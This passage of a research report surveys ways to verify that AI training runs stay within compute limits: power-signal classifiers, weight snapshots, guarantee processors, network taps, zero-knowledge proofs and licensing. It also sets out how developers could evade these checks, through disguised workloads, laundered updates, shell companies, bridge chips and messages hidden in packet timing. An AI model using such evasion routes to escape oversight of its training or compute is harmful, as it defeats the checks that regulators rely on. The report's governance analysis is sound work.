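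Only one of eight kinds of disguise hid a large share of the recordings, 73% in its strongest form and 55% in a weaker one. By combining evidence over time, the simulated verifier caught 44% of runs using the strongest form within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Combining evidence works when a hidden run triggers the detector noticeably more often than legitimate work does. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence did not accumulate, so watching for longer would not have helped. The verifier caught all runs using the weaker form within six hours.

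In small experiments, training with the two forms of this disguise also took 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same result. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a large model could be quite different. The detection figures come entirely from simulated power data, and nobody has tested the method on a real data centre's meter.

### Has anyone tested a low-communication run?

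None of these studies recorded a node taking part in a low-communication run. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used a single chip, and Monfared and colleagues didn't test training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated conventional training in a data centre.

Rahman and Tajdari came closest to testing a node like a Covenant-72B participant's. Their largest nodes had eight chips, in some cases B200s, which was the minimum for a participant. In 152 of their runs, the chips of one node shared a model of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A Covenant-72B participant did much the same between exchanges with the others. By the developers' timing, these exchanges took about 5% of the run, so most 30-second windows would contain only ordinary training. The classifier would very likely recognise an undisguised node of this kind.

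Recognition is less certain for other arrangements. If several nodes share one copy of the model, as in Orion-100B, chips may have to wait for intermediate results to arrive over slow connections, which could change the pattern in their power draw. Training could also be harder to recognise from a single meter for a large site, because separate DiLoCo nodes don't keep in step between exchanges and their power swings would partly cancel out. The combined swing of 100 similar nodes would be only about ten times that of one node.

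The largest unknown is whether disguised nodes can be detected. The high detection rates for multi-chip training come from tests on four families of disguise, all written with a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari did not test an evader who rewrites the low-level code that runs on the chip, which a well-funded developer could do. It would be easy to test whether undisguised nodes can be detected, since volunteers in a public run like Covenant-72B could record the same nine signals without slowing their chips.

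## Can an operator prove what was computed without revealing the model?

Power draw and similar signals can show at best that a chip was training. They can't show which model it was training, how much computation the run had already used or whether the run was permitted. A full record of the computation would show all this, but it contains the weights, data and methods that the operator most wants to keep secret. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check such a record without reading it.

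### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the scheme that several later proposals build on. It relies on each chip in a training run always holding the latest weights, or at least a share of them, in its memory.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the weights to the operator's storage and calculates their hash.
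2. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. For every training run, the operator keeps a transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
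5. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides test it on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both accept and that has no outside connection.
6. The verifier learns whether the transcript passed and whether the run obeyed the rules, for example on total computation.

The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. Even one chip's share of a large model contains millions of numbers, so a different run would be very unlikely to produce the same values.

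Snapshots can be rare. In Shavit's example, each chip takes one about every ten days. The verifier needs more inspections if the owner has more chips, and fewer if the run it wants to catch is larger. If an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10^25 FLOP, the verifier needs about 770 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end. If the limit is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, it needs 24,300.

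Several owners might each contribute a few chips to one run. Shavit proposes sampling from all owners as if they were one. With 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would require about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit thinks 232 inspectors could manage that, which is slightly fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

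None of this depends on how the chips are connected, so spreading a run over many sites doesn't help an evader as long as every chip is on the verifier's list. A DiLoCo node's transcript would also have to include the merged updates it received, because they change its weights.

### How many segments must the verifier recompute?

Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the run itself. Shavit borrows a cheaper test from proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The verifier picks random segments between two checkpoints, repeats only those, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them:

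chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for ten million segments as for ten thousand. If only 0.1% are false, the probability with 300 checks falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

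The fraction of capacity that matters depends on the size of the data centre. In Gloria Z's example, 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre was enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 116 days. A data centre ten times as large could do the same with 0.1%.

The cost depends on the length of the segments. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes 1.5 million steps, and one copy of its weights is 140 gigabytes. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the operator stores 210 terabytes, but 300 checks repeat 20% of the training. With one every 100 steps, the checks repeat only 2%, but the checkpoints take up 2.1 petabytes. (The real figures are higher, because training programs keep other running values for each weight, and a checkpoint has to include those as well.)

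The formula also assumes that the operator fixed the transcript before learning which segments the verifier would pick, which is why the hashes come first. It further assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false segments they land on, and 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding the violation.

The second assumption is the weak one. Other researchers have forged transcripts that passed the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit's problem is harder than the original because the operator knows the true transcript and might be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training run.

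Shavit offers some partial defences. Operators would have to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known formula, so they couldn't present one long run as several short ones. They would also have to commit to the data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret. Shavit leaves a provably secure test as an open problem.

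### Why two honest computations can disagree

Recomputation works best if the same calculation always gives the same result, which isn't true of ordinary training. Chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

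A chip adds thousands of products to compute each result, in an order that depends on its design, the software and which of its units finishes first. Two runs of the same computation on the same chip therefore give slightly different results, and the difference grows with every step.

The verifier can accept any result within a small distance of the recorded one, as proof of learning does, but an evader can exploit this margin. The alternative is to force the software to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the resulting slowdown in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, using eight H100s to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Repetitions matched to the last bit, and each step took 1.6% longer with text sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with sequences of 8,192.

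Repeating a computation exactly is harder when the chips of one machine split each layer between them and add up their partial results, as they do in many large runs. For large messages, the fast standard method of adding the results isn't repeatable, and the repeatable methods lose 64–89% of the link speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a special program for this step but haven't tested one.

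Different types of chip also group additions differently, so the trusted cluster needs either the same type of chip or software that imitates it exactly. This is harder for decentralised runs because they can mix chip types, as Google did when it tested Decoupled DiLoCo.

Even with a fixed order, chips sometimes produce a wrong result without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes around 10 million chip-hours, so it would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. A single mismatch therefore does not prove cheating, and an evader could try to pass off deliberate deviations as faults.

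### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Shavit's verifier checks the record afterwards, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a device that could check it while the chip runs. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, consists of a small guarantee processor and an enclosure that protects both it and the AI chip from tampering. The guarantee processor can issue a signed certificate that the chip has followed a rule, and the data behind the certificate never leaves the machine.

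In the strongest version, the interlock, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is a promising place for the interlock. The card already sits between the AI chip and other machines, and companies other than the chipmaker can build a replacement.

They suggest four ways to check the work:

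- The device logs hashes of memory at random moments, as in Shavit's scheme, and auditors later examine the matching data and code. The operator could keep the logs sealed unless there is an incident, much like an aircraft's flight recorder.
- The device scans unmodified work for typical patterns in power draw, memory use and traffic. Developers don't have to change anything, but the device can misclassify work just as the classifiers for power signals do.
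- The developer declares a compute graph, a list of every operation and the data it uses. The device repeats a small random part of each result to confirm it.
- Developers can use the chip only through an approved set of functions. These can leave out forbidden operations, or require the developer to state facts such as the size of the model.

The compute graph gives the strongest evidence, because the device compares the declaration with actual results. It also needs relatively little hardware. A Blackwell chip has 192 processing units, so a guarantee processor that could repeat one unit's work would need about 1/192 of the chip's speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the list grows by 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. A 16-chip node would produce about 14 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary disk can hold, but 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second, too much for every device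 to keep a full copy.

Hardly any of this exists yet. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power, so it is closer to Gargiulo and Kulp's current probes than to an interlock. The report's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers built the device into their products, those products would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier training. Add-on devices would be faster to deploy.

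*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that users might avoid more detailed checks if their devices confirm that the chips form only small clusters with limited bandwidth to the outside. A DiLoCo node fits that description, so it could also qualify for the exemption. The exemption would be safe only if the bandwidth limit were far below home broadband speeds, or if the device also checked what the chips computed.

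### Network taps and replay

A verifier can also leave the machines as they are and record the traffic between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, describes network taps that copy some of this traffic. A trusted cluster would later check the copied data against the work the operator declared. Taps can be added to existing AI chips, and because they don't have to be fast at AI work, their designers can concentrate on security. But the central task is to establish from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, and Baker and colleagues list it as unsolved. They also limit their study to thousands of chips in use for several months, so a single small node is outside its scope.

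*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes everything that passes and sends the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of what the tap sends. The operator can therefore confirm that the tap sends only hashes, and the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

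An operator could hide messages in the timing of data packets, or in parts of a packet that have no fixed content, such as randomly chosen sequence numbers. To prevent this, the device also changes the timing and replaces the numbers with new ones that the two sides generate jointly, so that neither can choose them.

The operator has to store the original data for as long as the agreement requires. When the verifier challenges a hash, the data goes to a secure facility, where machines repeat the declared computation and compare the output. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

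This would work against low-communication training too. A DiLoCo node inside such a data centre has to send out its updates, and replaying the declared inference jobs would not reproduce them. Merged weights could come in unnoticed as user prompts, which can contain anything, but a node that can't send its own updates contributes nothing to the run. Compressing the updates would help an evader only if they became small enough to hide in the variations that replay can't check, such as rounding differences.

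The tap makes it hard to get the result of hidden training out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop the training itself, and an employee could still leave with the result on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that someone monitors the whole building, which is feasible for a large data centre but hardly for hundreds of small offices. They also haven't built the device, although they expect a demonstration model to take a small team of engineers little more than a few months.

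Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool from 2023 that provides a limited version of a simpler record, the workload certificate, which is a signed statement that ties a model to the code and data that produced it. An operator can use these certificates to prove where a model came from, but could also train a second model without requesting a certificate for it. Baker and colleagues think secure boot might eventually force a chip to issue a certificate for everything it does.

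### Zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation needs machines that both sides accept, and rival states may never agree on any. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that need. This cryptographic method lets one party convince another that it knows secret values that satisfy a public condition, without revealing them. For training, an operator might prove that it knows a model and a dataset with given hashes, and that applying the agreed training steps to them produces the next set of weights.

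The operator translates the computation into a very large set of equations that only a correct computation satisfies. Software then produces a short proof that the operator knows a solution. The verifier can check this proof much faster than it could repeat the computation, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. The main drawback is that creating the proof takes a lot of computation.

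Some proofs avoid most of this work because they cover only a property of the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an operator prove that secret weights reach a claimed score on particular pieces of text, although the model's architecture has to be public. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the work needed to produce such a proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Because the proof covers only the finished model, it can't show how much computation the training took, so it is of little use for enforcing a compute threshold.

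A threshold needs proofs of the training steps themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that these are much harder than proofs of inference because training takes far longer, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next. The Kaizen system makes it easier to combine the proofs of many steps. ZkAudit first proves that the committed weights came from the committed dataset, then lets auditors ask further questions about both.

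The measured costs are still very high. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these results for existing systems:

- ZKML takes about an hour to prove inference with a GPT-2 model of 81 million parameters.
- zkLLM needs just under 15 minutes for one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters.
- VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step for a model of the same size, but only for low-rank adaptation.

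Baker and colleagues estimate that methods for proving what was computed without revealing the model would require about 500,000 times as much computation as training alone, so a step that now takes one second would take nearly six days. These methods also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

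### The 2026 blueprint

In a June 2026 preprint, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could reduce the overhead to 2–10% of a training run and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months. Peigné-Lefebvre works at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and Nguyen and Wang are at Sorbonne University.

In this design, the operator first publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, the operator's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, while a network tap hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks a step, and the operator repeats it on ordinary chips. The operator then proves, for randomly chosen numbers in the results, that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded output. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong,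 the probability that 4,605 checks miss all of them is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20.

Most of the saving comes from proving a sample instead of the whole computation. A proof for one complete step of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would still occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours and cost around $14,000. The auditor would therefore mostly challenge the operator to prove small parts of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a mixed set of challenges would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million training run.

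A compute threshold would need even fewer checks. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so an operator could understate it only by hiding parameters or training text. Extra parameters would change the shape of the weights, which the first proof reveals. If the operator used twice as much text as declared, half of the steps would contain text that isn't in the published dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

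An operator could also run extra steps on the declared text. In conventional training the tap would reveal this, because the machines exchange data at every step, so the number of exchanges shows the number of steps. But a DiLoCo node can run 500 steps between exchanges, and if its chips are all in one machine, the tap records nothing in between. The operator could insert a long block of hidden steps at a single point, and random checks of 1.5 million declared steps would be very unlikely to include that point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the design doesn't yet cover training across several sites. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

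The blueprint is therefore a research plan with one important part measured. The largest share of the 2–10% comes from adding in a fixed order, which was measured on a model about 1/58 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The proof system doesn't exist yet. Of 13 open problems, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the proof of a backward pass the riskiest, because nobody has produced one for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they write that failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

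| Method | What it shows | What the verifier learns | Overhead | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and recomputation (Shavit) | Logged weights came from the declared run | Hashes and test results | Not measured | Design, with no forgery-proof test yet |
| Guarantee processor (Petrie and Aarne) | The chip's work matches the declaration or keeps to a rule | A certificate, or data and code if auditors read the logs | Goal of no more than about 1–2% extra cost | Prototype that measures power |
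| Gateway tap and replay (Cankaya and colleagues) | Data leaving the site came from declared work | Hashes and test results | Not measured | Design |
| Existing zero-knowledge systems | One inference pass or fine-tuning step was correct | Usually the architecture | Minutes to an hour per proof | Research software |
| Zero-knowledge blueprint (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Sampled training steps followed the declared procedure | Number of layers and rough size | 2–10%, mostly estimated | Design, with the key proof not yet demonstrated |

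### Accounting for the rest of the chip's time

A perfect proof of one training run doesn't rule out a second run on the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore treat declared and undeclared work as separate problems. To rule out undeclared work at a known site, the operator has to account for all the time of the chips there, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

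A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can confirm 97% of these, 216,000 are left unconfirmed. At half of peak speed, that is enough for 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24. Over three months, the same gap would be enough to exceed the limit.

An operator can also hide spare chip time behind confirmed entries. The 70-billion-parameter run takes about 3.5 million chip-hours at 50% of peak speed. An operator who claims to have reached only 40% can declare 4.4 million. The transcript would be correct, but the extra chip-hours would be enough for a hidden run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. To prevent this, the verifier has to know how efficiently the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with how much power the verifier should then expect the work to draw. Power meters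 could help, because chips secretly doing other work would draw more power than the declared job explains.

Shavit's random snapshots sample all of a chip's time, not just the declared runs. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, 10,000 chips produce 1,000 snapshots a day. If 1% of the chips' time goes to hidden training, about ten of these will contain weights from it, and the operator needs a convincing transcript for each. The firmware can't yet reliably tell training from other work, such as climate modelling, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first, and their time would remain unexplained.

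Time accounting is least informative at a small site. A site with sixteen H100s needs about four years to reach the treaty's limit, so it could not have exceeded the limit alone in one year, even if the operator couldn't account for any of that time. The verifier would have to add up the unexplained time at many sites and find out whether it was used to train the same model.

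## How could reports from scattered chips be added up into one training run?

Evidence from individual chips is meant to replace the evidence that large, visible clusters used to provide. But in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect decentralised training to cause the most trouble for workload attestation and for limits on cluster size. A verifier may be unable to tell how large the effective cluster is, or what its chips are doing as a whole. They expect less trouble for licences and location reports, presumably because a chip needs a licence and has a location regardless of which other chips it works with.

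### What a single chip's report leaves out

An H100 that runs at 40% of its peak speed for a year performs:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 800 H100s running for a year. If a developer spreads it over 100 sites for one year, each site needs eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Each site then performs 10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of the European threshold and 0.1% of the Californian one. No chip's total stands out either, since any busy H100 performs about as many operations in a year.

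To add up reports from scattered chips, a verifier has to know which reports belong to the same model, and even perfect attestation of each chip wouldn't establish that. If accurate reports show that 100,000 H100s spent a year training, the chips have performed about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP between them. They could have trained 125 models at the European threshold or 100,000 tiny ones.

Location reports would help authorities search for distributed training runs. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signed messages from servers at known places, because the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Rahman argues that location checks on most AI chips would rule out distributed training, since authorities could find the nodes and would notice if many chips stopped reporting. But a map of chips doesn't show which ones are part of the same training run, and eight H100s in an office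 may be legal.

A verifier could instead trace the weights from node to node, restrict which chips can exchange data, or require a licence for all training.

### Tracing weights from node to node

In the simplest version, each node signs a hash of everything it sends and receives. If a hash from one node's outgoing record appears in another's incoming record, the two have exchanged data, and the verifier counts their FLOP together.

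Hash matching is easy to defeat. The nodes can send their updates to an ordinary server, which averages them and sends back the result, so that no hashes match. With 100 nodes and 70 billion weights, averaging takes about 7 trillion additions. A server without AI chips can do that in minutes, and rules on AI chips wouldn't cover it.

Petrie and Aarne propose a record that travels with the data. It relies on the guarantee processor, the device through which everything entering or leaving an AI chip would pass:

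1. The operator switches the chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor creates a new identifier for the session and sets its FLOP counter to zero.
2. When the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a separate FLOP count for each.
3. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips that are already there, it keeps the higher count.
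4. When weights leave the system, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. The sum of the counts is the computation that could have gone into the weights.

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000. A would then add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

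In DiLoCo, nodes exchange results in every round, so the error would grow quickly. If two nodes each do one unit of work per round and then add the other's running total to their own, they get:

| Rounds completed | Work actually done | Running total at each node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |

Separate counts give the right answer after any number of rounds, and they take little space. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips needs about 30 megabytes. At that rate, the 800 chips in the example would need about 24 kilobytes, which is negligible compared with a compressed update of 1.9 gigabytes.

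An operator could still try to get rid of the log by copying an update to an ordinary computer and then feeding it to another node as if it were new training data. Petrie and Aarne call this "laundering" and suggest two defences for data that arrives without a log. An auditor can examine samples of the data and certify that people wrote it. Otherwise, the operator has to wait before using the data, and a dated record of its hash proves how long it has existed.

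The waiting period works well against a run that continues in stages. Suppose the hardware stops every run at 10^26 FLOP and accepts outside data only after three months. A developer restarting from saved weights would need ten stages and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

For nodes that train in parallel, Petrie and Aarne think a delay of seconds might be enough. That may be true of ordinary training, which exchanges data at every step, but such a short delay would hardly affect low-communication training. Ten seconds would add less than 1% to Covenant-72B's rounds of about 21 minutes. A one-day delay would be a real obstacle, because it would allow at most 365 successive exchanges a year. A year-long run of 1.5 million steps would then have about 4,100 steps between exchanges, twice the longest gap in the original DiLoCo experiments.

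Customers' prompts can't be held for a day as training data can, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data in immediately and record the running total. But by Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 H100s can read up to 7.3 gigabytes of prompts a day. An allowance that large would be enough for nearly four compressed updates to a 70-billion-parameter model.

The log can also overstate the computation behind a model, because it records every possible influence. If a chip has worked on several unrelated jobs since it was last switched on, anything it sends carries the FLOP of all of them. A researcher who adapts a published model would inherit the log of its original training, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Regulators would have to decide which entries to disregard, and evaders would try to exploit those exceptions. The scheme also needs a guarantee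 processor with a trustworthy FLOP counter on every participating chip.

### Restricting which chips can exchange data

A verifier doesn't need to trace weights if it already knows which chips can work together. Besides the fixed sets of chips described earlier, O'Gara and colleagues consider an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of any chip it connects to, and only a regulator or another trusted body could raise the cap.

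Petrie and Aarne describe how encryption could enforce such rules, in a procedure called encrypted cluster formation. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor requests permission from a governance service and receives the public keys of the approved recipients. The processor then creates a session key to encrypt all its outgoing data, and sends that key in encrypted form to the approved recipients. Other chips can't read the data even if they intercept it. The devices could instead look up the public keys in a local table, but then the verifier would have no record of the cluster.

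With such a record, the verifier can calculate the largest training run a group of chips could perform, without having to recognise training or inspect any software. A group of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, whatever it computes. If it can't exchange data with other groups, it can't contribute to a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Encryption would take little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and the rest of its computer would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the fast links between chips would take about 3%.

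The restrictions would be a greater burden on people who have good reasons to train across several sites. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised methods could let owners of private data contribute to a model without handing the data over. Under this scheme, those owners would need permission to connect their chips. Repairs would also need approval, because a replacement chip has a new identity. Rahman cites one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours in the training of Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, a group of 16 chips would have about three failures a year.

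The scheme's weak point is the link between AI chips and ordinary computers, which the chips need at least to receive prompts and return answers. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator could use this link to pass data between chips that aren't allowed to connect directly. They suggest adding a short delay to the link, which would hinder conventional training, but nodes that exchange updates every 20 minutes can easily tolerate it. The scheme therefore also needs a cap on how much data can leave through the link, and that cap has the same narrow margins as any other interconnect limit.

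An evader could also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between groups. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this could be much cheaper than defeating a mechanism that requires tampering with every device. In the example, the evader would need to compromise only one chip at each site, or 100 of the 800.

### Requiring a licence for all training

Reports would not need to be added up if all training on covered chips required a licence. Eight unlicensed H100s training a model would break that rule regardless of how many other sites took part. The verifier would only have to establish that the chips were training, which power draw and similar signals can already indicate when the operator doesn't try to disguise it.

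The hardware could also enforce licences itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip, so the operator can't use it on another. Its serial number must be higher than the previous licence's, so nobody can use it twice. A meter on the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles, and the chip slows down or stops when it has used up the licence's allowance. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

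A clock-cycle counter can't distinguish training from inference, so this kind of licence has to cover all the chip's work. The licences show the regulator how much computation each licensee can perform. The regulator would notice if one company applied for 800 chip-years, but might not notice if 100 shell companies applied for eight each.

If only training needed a licence, chips could run inference without one, but they would have to recognise training reliably or run only approved software when unlicensed. Either version needs a secure meter or monitor, protected memory and a way to throttle the chip. Rahman writes that current hardware has no such licensing mechanism, and that developers can add one to existing chips only if those chips already have suitable firmware.

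This approach places the heaviest burden on ordinary users. A university group that trains a small model, or a company that adapts one to its own documents, would need permission for work that no threshold currently covers. Exempting small runs would help them, but a developer could then split a large run into exempt parts. An exemption for runs of up to 10^23 FLOP would cover every site in the example. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP. With that limit, the developer would have to split the run into 1,000 parts of less than one chip-year each. A single H100 can't hold a large model, and Rahman's simulator suggests that merging so many copies would waste much of the work, so a small exemption is much safer than a large one.

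Developers could also misdescribe their licensed projects. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could present the successive stages of one large run as several unrelated runs. The regulator would still have to check whether licensed projects belonged together, but it would have the applicants' names and the serial numbers of their chips.

Long licences give the regulator little control after it issues them, but short ones need frequent renewal. If licences run for a number of clock cycles instead of a period of time, an operator can leave chips idle and save their allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might expose this.

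### Who could add up a run across cloud providers?

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider can measure each job without any new hardware. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to combine these measurements. A provider first flags a job as possible training if its total computation, speed or bandwidth between machines exceeds a threshold. The procedure then adds up each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the combined computation or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

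One strength of this method is that it doesn't depend on the finer details of how a job behaves. A developer can add fake activity to a job but can't reduce the computation that training needs. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible if fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and if those providers verify their customers' identities and share reports on large jobs.

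The 100-site example shows how small jobs could go unflagged. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10^24. The same ratio under the European threshold would mean flagging jobs from 10^23 FLOP, exactly the amount each site performs. Splitting the run across a few more sites would bring every job below that level. The speed threshold wouldn't help, because they would set it at a speed that takes three to four years to train a frontier model, and each site is at least 25 times slower. The bandwidth threshold wouldn't help either, because it applies to links between machines and each site has only one machine.

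Even if the provider flagged the jobs, it would still have to link them to each other. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on data exchange a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training, which for the 70-billion-parameter model is about 210 petabytes per copy. A limit of a thousandth of that, 210 terabytes, would miss a Covenant-72B participant, which would upload only about 47 terabytes in a year. A limit of a ten-thousandth, 21 terabytes, would catch it, unless the jobs exchanged data through an intermediate server.

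Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the parts of a run hardly need to communicate, and that many small jobs would be harder to detect than a few large ones. They write that hardware attestation might then become necessary. They thought low-communication training was unlikely to defeat their method soon, partly because the experiments they cite used only four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a model trained since then, is about 70 times as large as the largest model in those experiments.

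The procedure also examines one customer at a time, so a developer could use a different shell company for each job. For small jobs, the provider would need to recognise that a job is training instead of relying on its size. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence against split runs fails if customers can disguise their training.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) considers it fairly easy for one provider to spot a run spread over its own data centres, but much harder for several providers to combine their data. It also argues that a developer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. This argument is strong if each share of the run needs thousands of chips, but weak if each share needs only a single server.

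Someone would also have to keep the combined record. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could report to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. They think the main difficulty is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure. Reports from attested chips raise the same issue, because whoever collects them learns which companies are training, with how many chips and with which partners.

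Rival states may not trust any single record-keeper. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party publish its own list of the public keys used in encrypted cluster formation, so that others can compare the lists. States could similarly keep separate registers of training. But if 50 of the 100 sites were in one country and 50 in another, each register would show only half the run, and the two states would have to share enough information to match the halves.

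### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, very little of the work may look like training. At the ratio of 1,000 forward passes to one backward pass that Kryś and colleagues give, with two operations per weight for each forward pass and four for each backward pass, the backward passes account for:

4 / (1,000 × 2 + 4) ≈ 0.2% of the computation

If this phase of training took 10^25 FLOP, the backward passes would take only 2 × 10^22, or about 1.6 chip-years. One of the 100 sites could do all of them. The other 99 would run only inference, and a perfect classifier would label them as not training. Scher and colleagues' treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A verifier who counted only backward passes would see a fifth of that limit.

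Developers have already tried reinforcement learning across scattered sites. Kryś and colleagues mention INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained this way, which seems to perform worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether decentralisation is the cause.

Each way of adding up reports handles reinforcement learning differently. A training licence would apply only to the site that updates the weights, so the verifier would have to find that one site among many. Restricting connections would have little effect on the other sites, whose traffic looks like that of a chatbot service. Petrie and Aarne's log includes inference, because each attempt at a problem carries the FLOP count of the chip that produced it. But they point out that the log may miss work on messages a chip never sends, such as failed attempts. The counter is cumulative, so the count in a later message from the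 same chip would include the work on earlier failures. An operator could avoid this by restarting the chip after a failure, which creates a new session and resets the counter to zero.

The log can also overstate the computation used for training. If a company serves customers all day and uses a few of their conversations for training, the log would count all the computation on those chips towards the new model, although nearly all of it went into answering customers. Regulators would have to decide how much of this inference counts as training before they could tell whether the run exceeded a threshold.

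### Parts trained independently

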